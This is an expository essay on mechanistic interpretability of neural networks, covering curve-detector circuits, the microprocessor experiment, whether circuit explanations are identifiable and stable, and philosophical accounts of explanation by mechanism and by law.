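The reading is still approximate. Besides its strong connections, each curve detector has many weak ones whose role Olah and colleagues do not understand. One weak connection hardly matters, but a hundred inputs with weights of 0.02, all active at 1, contribute as much as a single such input with a weight of 2. The grids are also slightly idealised. This part of InceptionV1 computes each connection in two stages, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, which ignores the cut-off at zero between them. Neither point casts much doubt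 on what the curve detectors do, but both are reasons to test any claim to have read a circuit from its weights.

### Testing claims by changing the weights

Olah and colleagues thought interpretability in 2020 resembled what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a field without a paradigm. Its researchers did not agree on what they were studying, which methods to use or how to judge the results. Researchers trained in deep learning tended to want to judge results with a benchmark that would score each interpretability method, while those from human-computer interaction tended to prefer user studies, in which people try out the explanations.

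Olah and colleagues proposed a standard from natural science: interpretability researchers should make claims about a network that could turn out to be false, then try to disprove them. Benchmarks and user studies mostly measure whether a method is useful, and a wrong explanation can still be useful or popular. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. They often look convincing, so users might well like them even if they are wrong. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a test in which researchers set layers of a network to random values and the maps barely changed, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned.

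Changing a circuit's weights is a direct way to apply this standard. If the account of the curve detectors is right, deleting the arc of positive weights should stop a neuron from responding to curves, and rotating the arc should change the orientation it responds to most strongly. The circuit for dog heads has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, so damaging the right-facing pathway should mainly affect how the whole network classifies animals that face right. When researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network did misclassify animals facing right.

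If a circuit is small enough, researchers can prove claims about its behaviour mathematically. But such claims cover very little. An exact account of one curve detector, for example, isn't enough to predict which label InceptionV1 will give to a photograph.

There is another problem with relying on falsifiability, which is that people can rescue almost any explanation by adding exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore borrow a further requirement from the physicist David Deutsch, that a good explanation should be hard to vary. They measure it with

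$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data, and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases this quantity. Someone who says "this neuron detects curves, except in these 40 photographs" fits the data better than someone who says "this neuron detects curves", but pays for it with a more complex explanation. The formula gives no verdict until somebody chooses a measure of complexity, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss several, including the number of things an explanation mentions and the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these can rank the same explanations differently.

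### Matching the outputs or matching the steps

Weight editing is valuable largely because different processes can produce identical outputs. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network, while an explanatorily faithful one also matches the network's intermediate steps.

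Consider two programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. One keeps a running total. The other multiplies $n$ by $n+1$ and halves the result. For $n = 4$ they work as follows:

| Program | Intermediate values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | 1, 3, 6 | 10 |
| Multiply and halve | 20 | 10 |

The programs agree for every $n$, so testing inputs and outputs can't tell them apart. Suppose a researcher claims that the second program keeps a running total. This implies that when $n = 4$, the program holds the number 6 at some point, and that adding 1 to it would change the answer to 11. But the second program never holds a 6. Its only intermediate value is 20, and adding 1 to that changes the output to 10.5. The researcher's explanation correctly predicts the program's output for every $n$ but is wrong about how the program computes it.

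Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness for a network, over a set of inputs, as the extent to which the values an explanation gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there. In the network that adds modulo 113, the explanation uses sines and cosines, but the network spreads these values over many neurons. A researcher therefore has to decide which combination of neurons to compare with each value, and a sufficiently generous choice could make a poor explanation look faithful.

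The definition also assumes that the network has steps worth matching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis. On this view, trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They contrast it with a more traditional picture of a network as an oracle, whose predictions people can believe only because it has been right before or because they trust the way it was produced. If the network contains an explanation, people who extract it can also judge a prediction by how the network reached it.

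Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument for the hypothesis starts from the training data. The data come from a world with regularities, so they can be described more briefly than by listing every example. A network that does well on examples it has never seen has no stored answers for them, so it must have learned some of these regularities and must have some internal structure that captures them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an ideal account of how that structure produces the network's behaviour an "ur-explanation".

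Every network computes its outputs through intermediate steps, even one that has merely memorised random answers. Having such steps therefore does not show that a network contains anything more compact than a list of answers. Success on unseen examples is evidence that it does, as the network that learned to add on a circle did. But the compact thing need not be one tidy algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. A faithful explanation of such a network would be equally untidy.

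### What neuroscientists' methods found in a microprocessor

Even if a network contains a neat process, researchers might not find it, and they usually have no known answer to check their results against. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely. They took the idea from a 2002 essay in which Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. Lazebnik imagined biologists buying many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles at short range, and recording which damaged parts went with which faults.

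Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, accurately enough to run games on a simulated copy. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal. They could record every transistor at every moment, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Transistors are also much simpler than brain cells, and the simulation had no randomness, so in most respects the problem was far easier than the one neuroscientists face.

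They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts it needs, for instance to add the numbers in two registers (small internal stores). The part that does arithmetic contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

To imitate the study of brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, stopped two in 200, and stopped just one in 186. (These published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor helps to carry out some simple operation, such as addition, and none is specialised for a game. It would therefore be wrong to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors",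 because whether a game depends on a transistor reveals little about what the transistor does.

The other methods had similarly mixed results:

| Method | What it picked up | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Transistors that hold data, and ones that control the registers | It suggested several types of transistor, though the chip has one physical type |
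| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few strong relationships | None of the five examples shown is directly related to brightness |
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are side effects of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, including that of the registers on the accumulator, which stores results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall* |
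| Summarising all the activity in six components | The chip's clock, and the signal for reading or writing memory | It gave little insight into how the chip processes information |

The processor has an excellent explanation in terms of its components, which engineering students learn from textbooks. The experiment is therefore evidence that standard methods can miss such an explanation even with perfect data, not that component-level explanation doesn't work.

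This is worrying for interpretability because some of its methods are similar to the ones that failed. Researchers remove neurons to see what the network can no longer do, and they look for relationships between a neuron's activity and what is in the picture. Olah and colleagues took three of their seven arguments for curve detectors from visual neuroscience, and they defend the evidence partly by saying that it seems to meet that field's standards. If removing a neuron makes a network worse at recognising dogs, the neuron still might not be specific to dogs, just as the transistors that Donkey Kong needed were not specific to that game.

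But interpretability researchers have advantages that Jonas and Kording gave up. Jonas and Kording only watched the chip start up three games, without controlling which instructions it executed. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been far more informative with that control, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to look for them. Researchers who study a network can show it a single drawn curve, or train it only on modular addition. The weight-based arguments about curve detectors are also stronger than anything in the processor experiment, which used the complete wiring diagram mainly to sort transistors into groups. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding standard for understanding a brain region, which is the ability to replace it with an artificial component. The handmade curve circuit comes fairly close to meeting that standard.

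These advantages are greatest for simple tasks. A language model answering an ordinary question is more like a processor running *Donkey Kong*, because many operations run at once and nobody has a complete list of them.

### From circuits to the whole network

Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in the online publication AI Frontiers, think the whole project is misguided because large networks are complex systems. In a complex system, a huge number of parts interact through many weak connections, and the whole has properties that a few of those parts would not have. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

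A model's size also makes it harder to explain. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. The explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a short explanation existed, the model could probably have been vastly smaller to begin with. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". They also warn that shortening an explanation means leaving out unusual cases, in which a system is often most dangerous.

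One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers identified a group of components that seemed responsible for a particular task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, which suggests that other parts of the model were also involved.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers this general line of argument by saying that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up. The point about biologists is good, since they have explained a great deal about the heart without reducing an organism to a paragraph. Demanding an explanation that short therefore seems too strict. The rest of the reply is weaker.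 The microprocessor was also closed and deterministic, and people had designed every transistor in it, yet the methods that Jonas and Kording tried on it still failed. Also, nobody designed the weights of a network. Potts accepts that current approaches may prove inadequate but is optimistic that researchers will find better ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi put forward a more ambitious answer, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. According to its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence; according to its weak form, they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms apply only to intelligences whose knowledge falls within some limit of complexity, which they leave for others to define. The principle would be false if networks depended heavily on "alien concepts", which are essential to what a network does but impossible to translate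 into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw an analogy with the theory of computation, in which any universal computer can simulate any other. People may similarly be universal explainers, able to understand any mind of a comparable kind, given enough time, good explanations, and aids to memory and thought.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this principle a conjecture. They don't argue that it is true, only that interpretability needs at least its weak form, since researchers can't explain networks to people if most of what matters is incomprehensible. The principle therefore doesn't rebut Hendrycks and Hiscott. Even if it is true, it does not imply that the explanations will be short. An explanation that took people several lifetimes to understand would satisfy it, but would be little help to someone who has to decide this month whether a model is safe.

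The disagreement is partly about what counts as a component. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends interpretability against the charge of reductionism by pointing out that scientists find mechanisms at many levels. A brain cell's firing can be one step in an explanation of behaviour, and can itself be explained by channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane. Neither level is more mechanistic than the other. Likewise, meteorologists ignore individual molecules but talk about fronts and pressure systems, which are parts of the atmosphere that affect one another.

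On this view, Hendrycks and Hiscott have a strong case against explaining a large network one neuron at a time, but a much weaker one against explaining it by parts. In representation engineering, the alternative they recommend, researchers look for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons. Features defined as directions are also patterns across neurons, so the two approaches are closer than they suggest. The worry about unusual cases applies to both, because a high-level summary also leaves things out.

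Williams and colleagues argue, however, that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so researchers cannot choose the right parts until they have said which behaviour they want to explain. Each of InceptionV1's dog neurons may count as a part in an explanation of how it recognises dogs, but the relevant part in an explanation of how it recognises cars is a pattern across several of those same neurons. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition for researchers to discover.

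They think this is a reason to study behaviour more carefully, not to give up on finding mechanisms. This includes studying the odd cases in which a model breaks down, because these help to show which mechanisms could be responsible. For example, a researcher trying to find out whether someone adds numbers with a running total could learn a lot from that person's mistakes.

This dependence on behaviour does create a problem for the fourth premise. If researchers pick out each circuit to explain one behaviour, the circuits may overlap and interact, and a large collection of them will not necessarily explain the whole network. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that explainable AI in general has a related problem, because its divide-and-conquer strategy fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know if the system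 is to be safe. They recommend more mechanistic research, coordinated as in the life sciences, into how a system's functions are organised.

Users usually interact with a network through software that may give it tools, run it many times or combine it with other networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an explanation of the network alone may not explain what this larger system does.

Engineers can explain a processor by its adders and registers because they also know how those parts work together in the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Olah and colleagues had no comparable account of InceptionV1. After studying how it detects curves, dogs and cars, they wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model".

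## Whether a network has a single correct mechanistic explanation

Two teams can study the same network carefully and still propose mechanisms that contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin *Evaluating Explanations* with an example from papers published in 2023 and 2024, in which both explanations seemed valid. One team may have made a mistake, but it would be more troubling if both explanations passed every test the field normally uses, because then nobody could say which team was wrong.

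Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if data could in principle determine its value. For example, if measurements depend only on the sum of two unknown numbers, and that sum is 10, more measurements of the same kind can't show whether the numbers are 4 and 6 or 1 and 9. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, calling an explanation of a given behaviour identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

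People who see interpretability as discovery assume there is a fact about how the network works. If thousands of incompatible explanations meet the field's standards, then meeting those standards is poor evidence that anyone has found that fact. People who see it as engineering can accept rival explanations as long as they lead to the same predictions about what will happen when someone changes the network. Whether researchers can identify a single explanation also matters for finding laws, because it is hard to say whether two networks share a circuit without knowing which circuit each one has.

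### Counting the explanations of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 only when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check for A without B, check for B without A, and answer 1 if either check succeeds. The two methods use different intermediate values:

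| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An explanation of the network must specify which intermediate values it computes and which neurons hold them. Méloux and colleagues tried two search strategies, which correspond to the main ways researchers study larger models.

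They ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit by choosing a cut-off and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. Much of the ambiguity comes from this choice. For example, if a neuron's activation is A + B, its values for the four inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5. An interpretation is valid only if the later neurons also fit some logical operation. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

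**Choosing an algorithm and locating it.** They also started from the two methods in the table and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They tested the matches using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system at a high level. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, then check whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

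They make the change by copying a value from the run on one input into the run on another. Suppose the algorithm is "at least one but not both". For the input (0, 0), "at least one" is 0 and the answer is 0. For (0, 1), "at least one" is 1. If we put that 1 into the run on (0, 0), where "not both" is already 1, the algorithm's answer changes to 1. To test the network, they record the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold "at least one" while it processes (0, 1), insert them while it processes (0, 0), and check whether it now answers 1. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

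As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Some of this variety is superficial. In one circuit, a neuron takes its inputs from a "not both" neuron and a "neither" neuron. Two of the listed interpretations differ only in whether it computes "at least one" of these or copies the first. Those operations disagree only if "not both" is 0 while "neither" is 1, a combination no ordinary input can produce. The algorithm-first test can also be quite strict. In another network of the same size, only four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed, and all four are longer or shorter versions of "at least one but not both". But in the original network, two methods with different intermediate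 values both passed every swap.

It's hard to know how far this applies to larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which were only three neurons wide. They also found that training a network on more logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is far larger than these networks, which might give it more explanations, but it also has far more to do, which might give it fewer. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why it would.

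### When any algorithm fits any network

In larger networks, a variable rarely has dedicated neurons, so researchers need a more flexible way to match algorithms to activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated how flexible the matching can be before it becomes useless as a test.

The matching relies on a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, which turns a layer's activations $h$ into an equally long list of new numbers. Researchers let some of these numbers stand for a variable in the algorithm, swap them between two inputs, and convert the result back into activations:

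$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}[\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}})]\big).$$

They train $\phi$ so that the network's answers after the swaps agree with the algorithm's. If $\phi$ leaves the activations unchanged, each variable must correspond to whole neurons. If $\phi$ is linear, a variable can correspond to a set of directions, which fits the usual definition of a feature. The definition of causal abstraction requires neither, so $\phi$ could also be a complicated function such as another neural network.

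Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The theorem has some other conditions, but they are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible answer.
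- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The reason is roughly that $\phi$ can work as a huge lookup table. Each input leaves a distinct pattern in the layer, so $\phi$ can convert that pattern into whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can produce a pattern that makes the later layers output the algorithm's answer.

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps to test whether researchers could find in practice what the theorem says is possible. They used the Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times. With a sufficiently complex $\phi$, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size,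 whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the computation it was supposed to reveal.

Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions prevents this. In a model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, which began to appear around training step 3,000. This suggests that linear maps are the right choice, an intuition Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too.

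Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. It seems sensible to require any explanation to hold on new material. A map can also fail to match an algorithm because the map is too small. Further experiments suggested this was why, on a simpler task, one algorithm stayed near 50% accuracy even with non-linear maps.

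The linear restriction assumes that networks store information along directions, and there is strong evidence that they do not always do so. Researchers who keep the restriction may therefore miss a real mechanism, but dropping it may lead them to "find" one in random numbers. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks and recommend deciding case by case. How much a swapping experiment reveals therefore depends on researchers' assumptions about features.

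### Circuits that change with the examples

Researchers looking for circuits in language models also face the more ordinary problem of estimating the circuit from a sample of examples. In a typical study of grammar, they pair a sentence that begins "The book on the table" with an altered version that begins "The books on the table". For each connection in the model, they measure how much the output changes when that connection carries its value from the altered sentence. They average the results over many pairs and keep the connections with the largest averages.

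Méloux, Portet and Peyrard argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026) that researchers should treat an interpretability result like any other statistical estimate and report its uncertainty. They repeated the whole procedure on 100 resampled datasets, and also varied the prompt wording and the method's settings. They tested GPT-2 small, long a standard model in this research, and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

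The circuits were very unstable. Even the exact importance of a connection varied widely between examples of the same kind. The faster approximations that most researchers use added further error. The final step, which either includes a connection or leaves it out, could turn small differences in importance into large differences between circuits.

Better measurement can remove some of this instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify a flaw in the leading approximation. This method moves gradually from the altered input to the original, averages the output's sensitivity to a connection along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in the connection's activation. Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in the first half of the path, where the sensitivity is 2, and by 0.1 in the second half, where the sensitivity is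 10. The method gives 6 × 1 = 6. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each sensitivity by the change in activation at that point and add the results, which gives 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.8. Across several samples of 1,000 examples, the circuits their method found overlapped with one another at least as much as those from the older method, and often more.

Circuits found with a more accurate method still depended on wording. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on making verbs agree with their subjects, using several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits for templates in the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They saw a similar dependence on templates in another model and on two other tasks. Training models to use fewer connections, which might have forced them to rely on one circuit, did not clearly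 remove this dependence.

This differs from the XOR network, where many explanations fitted the same behaviour on the same inputs. GPT-2 small may have exactly one correct explanation for each kind of sentence, in which case it would be a mistake to look for a single circuit for agreement. Another team has proposed looking for a circuit for each template instead. Wu and colleagues are less hopeful, because the possible templates are endless and a researcher who changes a known circuit cannot reliably predict what will happen with a new one. A finding that holds for only one way of phrasing a task can still be true, but it is far from general enough to be a law.

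### An argument for one underlying explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network has only one ur-explanation, their term for the ideal account of how its internal structure produces its behaviour. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. Putnam argued that scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true.

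Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument twice. First, networks predict unseen data very well, which would be miraculous if their internal structure did not correspond to structure in the world, so there is something in the network to explain. Second, it would be a remarkable coincidence if a researcher's explanation predicted the activations in every layer, including after interventions, without roughly matching the network's own steps. They then state, without a separate argument, that ur-explanations are unique.

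The argument gives a good reason to take successful explanations seriously, but it doesn't show that only one is correct. If many incompatible explanations are equally successful, their success can't show which one is true. Success is also impressive only when failure was a real possibility. XOR has just four inputs, so an explanation of it has few chances to fail. An alignment map is trained to make the swaps succeed, so a perfect score on an untrained language model is not surprising.

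Explanatory faithfulness is stricter than the standard in either experiment, because an algorithm can pass the swapping test while leaving most of the neurons unexplained. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring explanations to account for all of a network's states and to give a causal justification for anything they leave out. This would probably eliminate many of the candidates, but more than one could remain.

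Every network has one explanation that nobody disputes, which is the complete record of its multiplications and additions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is rarely illuminating. It becomes harder to identify a single correct explanation when people simplify that record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best simplification depends on the concepts a person already has and on what the person wants to do. So someone can believe that there is a single fact about how a network computes its answers and still expect more than one good explanation of it.

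### Choosing between rivals

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and philosophers have studied the qualities scientists look for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these qualities explanatory virtues and regard them as reliable signs that an explanation is true. Their list includes simplicity, being hard to vary, fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made), and lawfulness (appealing to general principles about networks).

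Another virtue is scope, or how well an explanation connects separate observations. For observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this with

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of 1/2. If the observations are independent under that explanation, the pair has a probability of 1/4 and the explanation scores $\log 1 = 0$. If they always occur together, the pair has a probability of 1/2 and the score is $\log 2$, or one bit. An explanation that covers many behaviours of a network with one mechanism would score higher than a collection of unrelated circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that current methods neglect scope, simplicity and lawfulness.

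Preferring simpler explanations narrows the choice in the XOR networks but does not always settle it. In the network where four formulas passed, two of them need four intermediate values each, while "at least one but not both" needs only two, so simplicity favours it. But two different neurons could equally well hold "at least one", and neither choice is simpler. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation.

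A network also may not work in the way that seems simplest to people. The network that adds on a circle, for example, does not. When experiments can't decide between explanations, choosing the simplest is reliable only if training tends to produce mechanisms that are simple in the same sense.

Scope and fruitfulness seem more promising, because they give researchers a reason to collect new evidence. For example, Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map looked perfect until they tested it on unfamiliar names.

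### Whether several explanations do any harm

Some researchers may not need to choose between explanations. Philosophers who defend explanatory pluralism point out that explanations often coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this harmless variety by fixing both the behaviour to be explained and the type of simplification. But they also take seriously the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a network.

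Critics of the swapping method observed that a swap can activate a dormant pathway, in which case the resulting explanation may misrepresent how the network normally works. One reply from defenders was that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the network. Both points can be correct, and which matters more depends on what the explanation is for.

Even on the pragmatic view, some rival explanations are less safe to use than others. An engineer might try to remove a behaviour from a network by disabling a circuit that can produce it. If other circuits can also produce it, as in the XOR network, the behaviour may survive. So even an engineer who doesn't care which circuit is the "real" one needs to know about the others.

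Other sciences have a similar problem, which philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. These posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Mechanics is still a science even though physicists choose between the formulations for convenience.

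Some rival explanations of a network differ only in how they label the same thing. For example, no experiment can distinguish saying that a neuron holds "both" from saying that it holds "not both" with the labels reversed. But many other explanations differ over what particular neurons do, and researchers can test these by setting any neuron to any value and observing the effect. If several of these explanations remain after testing, the only reason may be that the standard tests are too weak to tell them apart.

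## How explaining by mechanism differs from explaining by law

The competing explanations of the XOR network differ in which neurons they say do what, but each lists some parts of the network and describes how those parts produce its output. Many mid-twentieth-century philosophers of science would have called such a description incomplete because it includes no general law.

### Deriving an event from a law

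Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the classic account of explanation by law. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises. To explain this, we state some conditions (the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and the water is hot) and some laws (glass and mercury expand as they warm, mercury expands much more, and glass conducts heat slowly). The glass warms first and expands, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands and rises. In symbols,

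$$L_1, \dots, L_r,\; C_1, \dots, C_k \;\vdash\; E,$$

where the $L$s are laws, the $C$s are conditions, $E$ describes the event, and $\vdash$ means that $E$ follows logically.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for a good explanation. The description of the event must follow from the premises, the derivation must need at least one general law, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and the premises must be true. Anyone who had such an explanation beforehand could have predicted the event. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" is incomplete, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright.

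The best-known counterexample involves a flagpole. If a pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 45° above the horizon, we can deduce that its shadow on level ground is 10 metres long, because light travels in straight lines. This deduction explains the length of the shadow. But we can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. The second deduction meets all four requirements, yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow. Similarly, we can infer from an active curve detector that there is probably a curve in the photograph, but the detector doesn't explain why the curve is there.

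### Tracing how parts produce an event

Problems like this helped make mechanistic explanation popular, as Hochstein recounts in *Mechanistic Mayhem*. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing conditions.

One brain cell signals to another by releasing molecules that diffuse across a small gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while diffusing and binding are activities. Their organisation also matters, because the signal would not get across if the cells were too far apart. If a biologist draws a diagram with an arrow from A to B but can't say what activity the arrow represents, the explanation is incomplete.

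*Explanation* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005) similarly defines a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Despite the word "function", a mechanism doesn't need a designer. Hochstein points out that recent accounts allow a mechanism's parts to be spread out and to lack clear boundaries, unlike the gears of a watch. These accounts fit neural networks much better than older ones, since a feature may be spread over many neurons and nobody chose its weights.

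Philosophers disagree about whether mechanisms depend on laws. In Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition, a mechanism's parts interact "according to direct causal laws". Machamer and colleagues object that biologists rarely have such laws. Ohm's law describes some aspects of signalling between brain cells, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Biologists can still say what would have happened if one letter of a gene had been different, provided the cell's protein-making machinery worked as usual.

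Neural networks fit Glennan's definition unusually well. In a network like InceptionV1, each unit in a convolutional layer follows the same arithmetic rule. But the rule also applies to a network with random weights, so it can't by itself explain why a particular unit detects curves. To explain that, researchers have to describe how the weights are organised.

### "How does it work?" and "What are the laws?"

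The philosopher Robert Cummins used these two questions as the title of an essay in 2000. He argued that what psychologists call laws are mostly effects, meaning regularities that themselves need explaining. In the McGurk effect, for instance, people who hear the syllable "ba" while watching someone mouth "ga" often perceive "da". Psychologists can use the effect to predict what the next listener will report, but it does not explain why listeners hear "da". To explain that, they need to find out how the brain combines sound with vision.

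The delayed improvement called grokking is an effect in Cummins's sense. Saying that networks trained in a certain way suddenly get much better at unseen sums would let us predict the next case, but it would explain little, a bit like saying opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep. Nanda and colleagues explained the improvement by tracing how one circuit formed and how the memorised answers disappeared.

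Hempel and Oppenheim would have pointed out that scientists can also explain a regularity by deriving it from a broader one. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth, and the derivation doesn't depend on what is inside the falling body. So scientists can explain an effect in at least two ways, by looking inside the system or by showing that the effect is a special case of a broader regularity. Cummins thought that psychologists should mostly look inside, because the regularities they study hold only for systems organised in a particular way. Whether interpretability researchers should do the same depends on whether there are broader regularities from which they could derive the effects they study.

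### What makes a general statement a law

Before looking for such regularities, researchers need to know what would count as one. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, describes this as one of the most vexing problems for explanation by law.

If a basket contains only red apples, "every apple in this basket is red" is true and general, but we wouldn't use it to explain why a particular apple is red. It doesn't support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. A green apple would have stayed green if it had been put in the basket. By contrast, "all copper conducts electricity" supports counterfactuals, because a wooden spoon would have conducted electricity if it had been made of copper.

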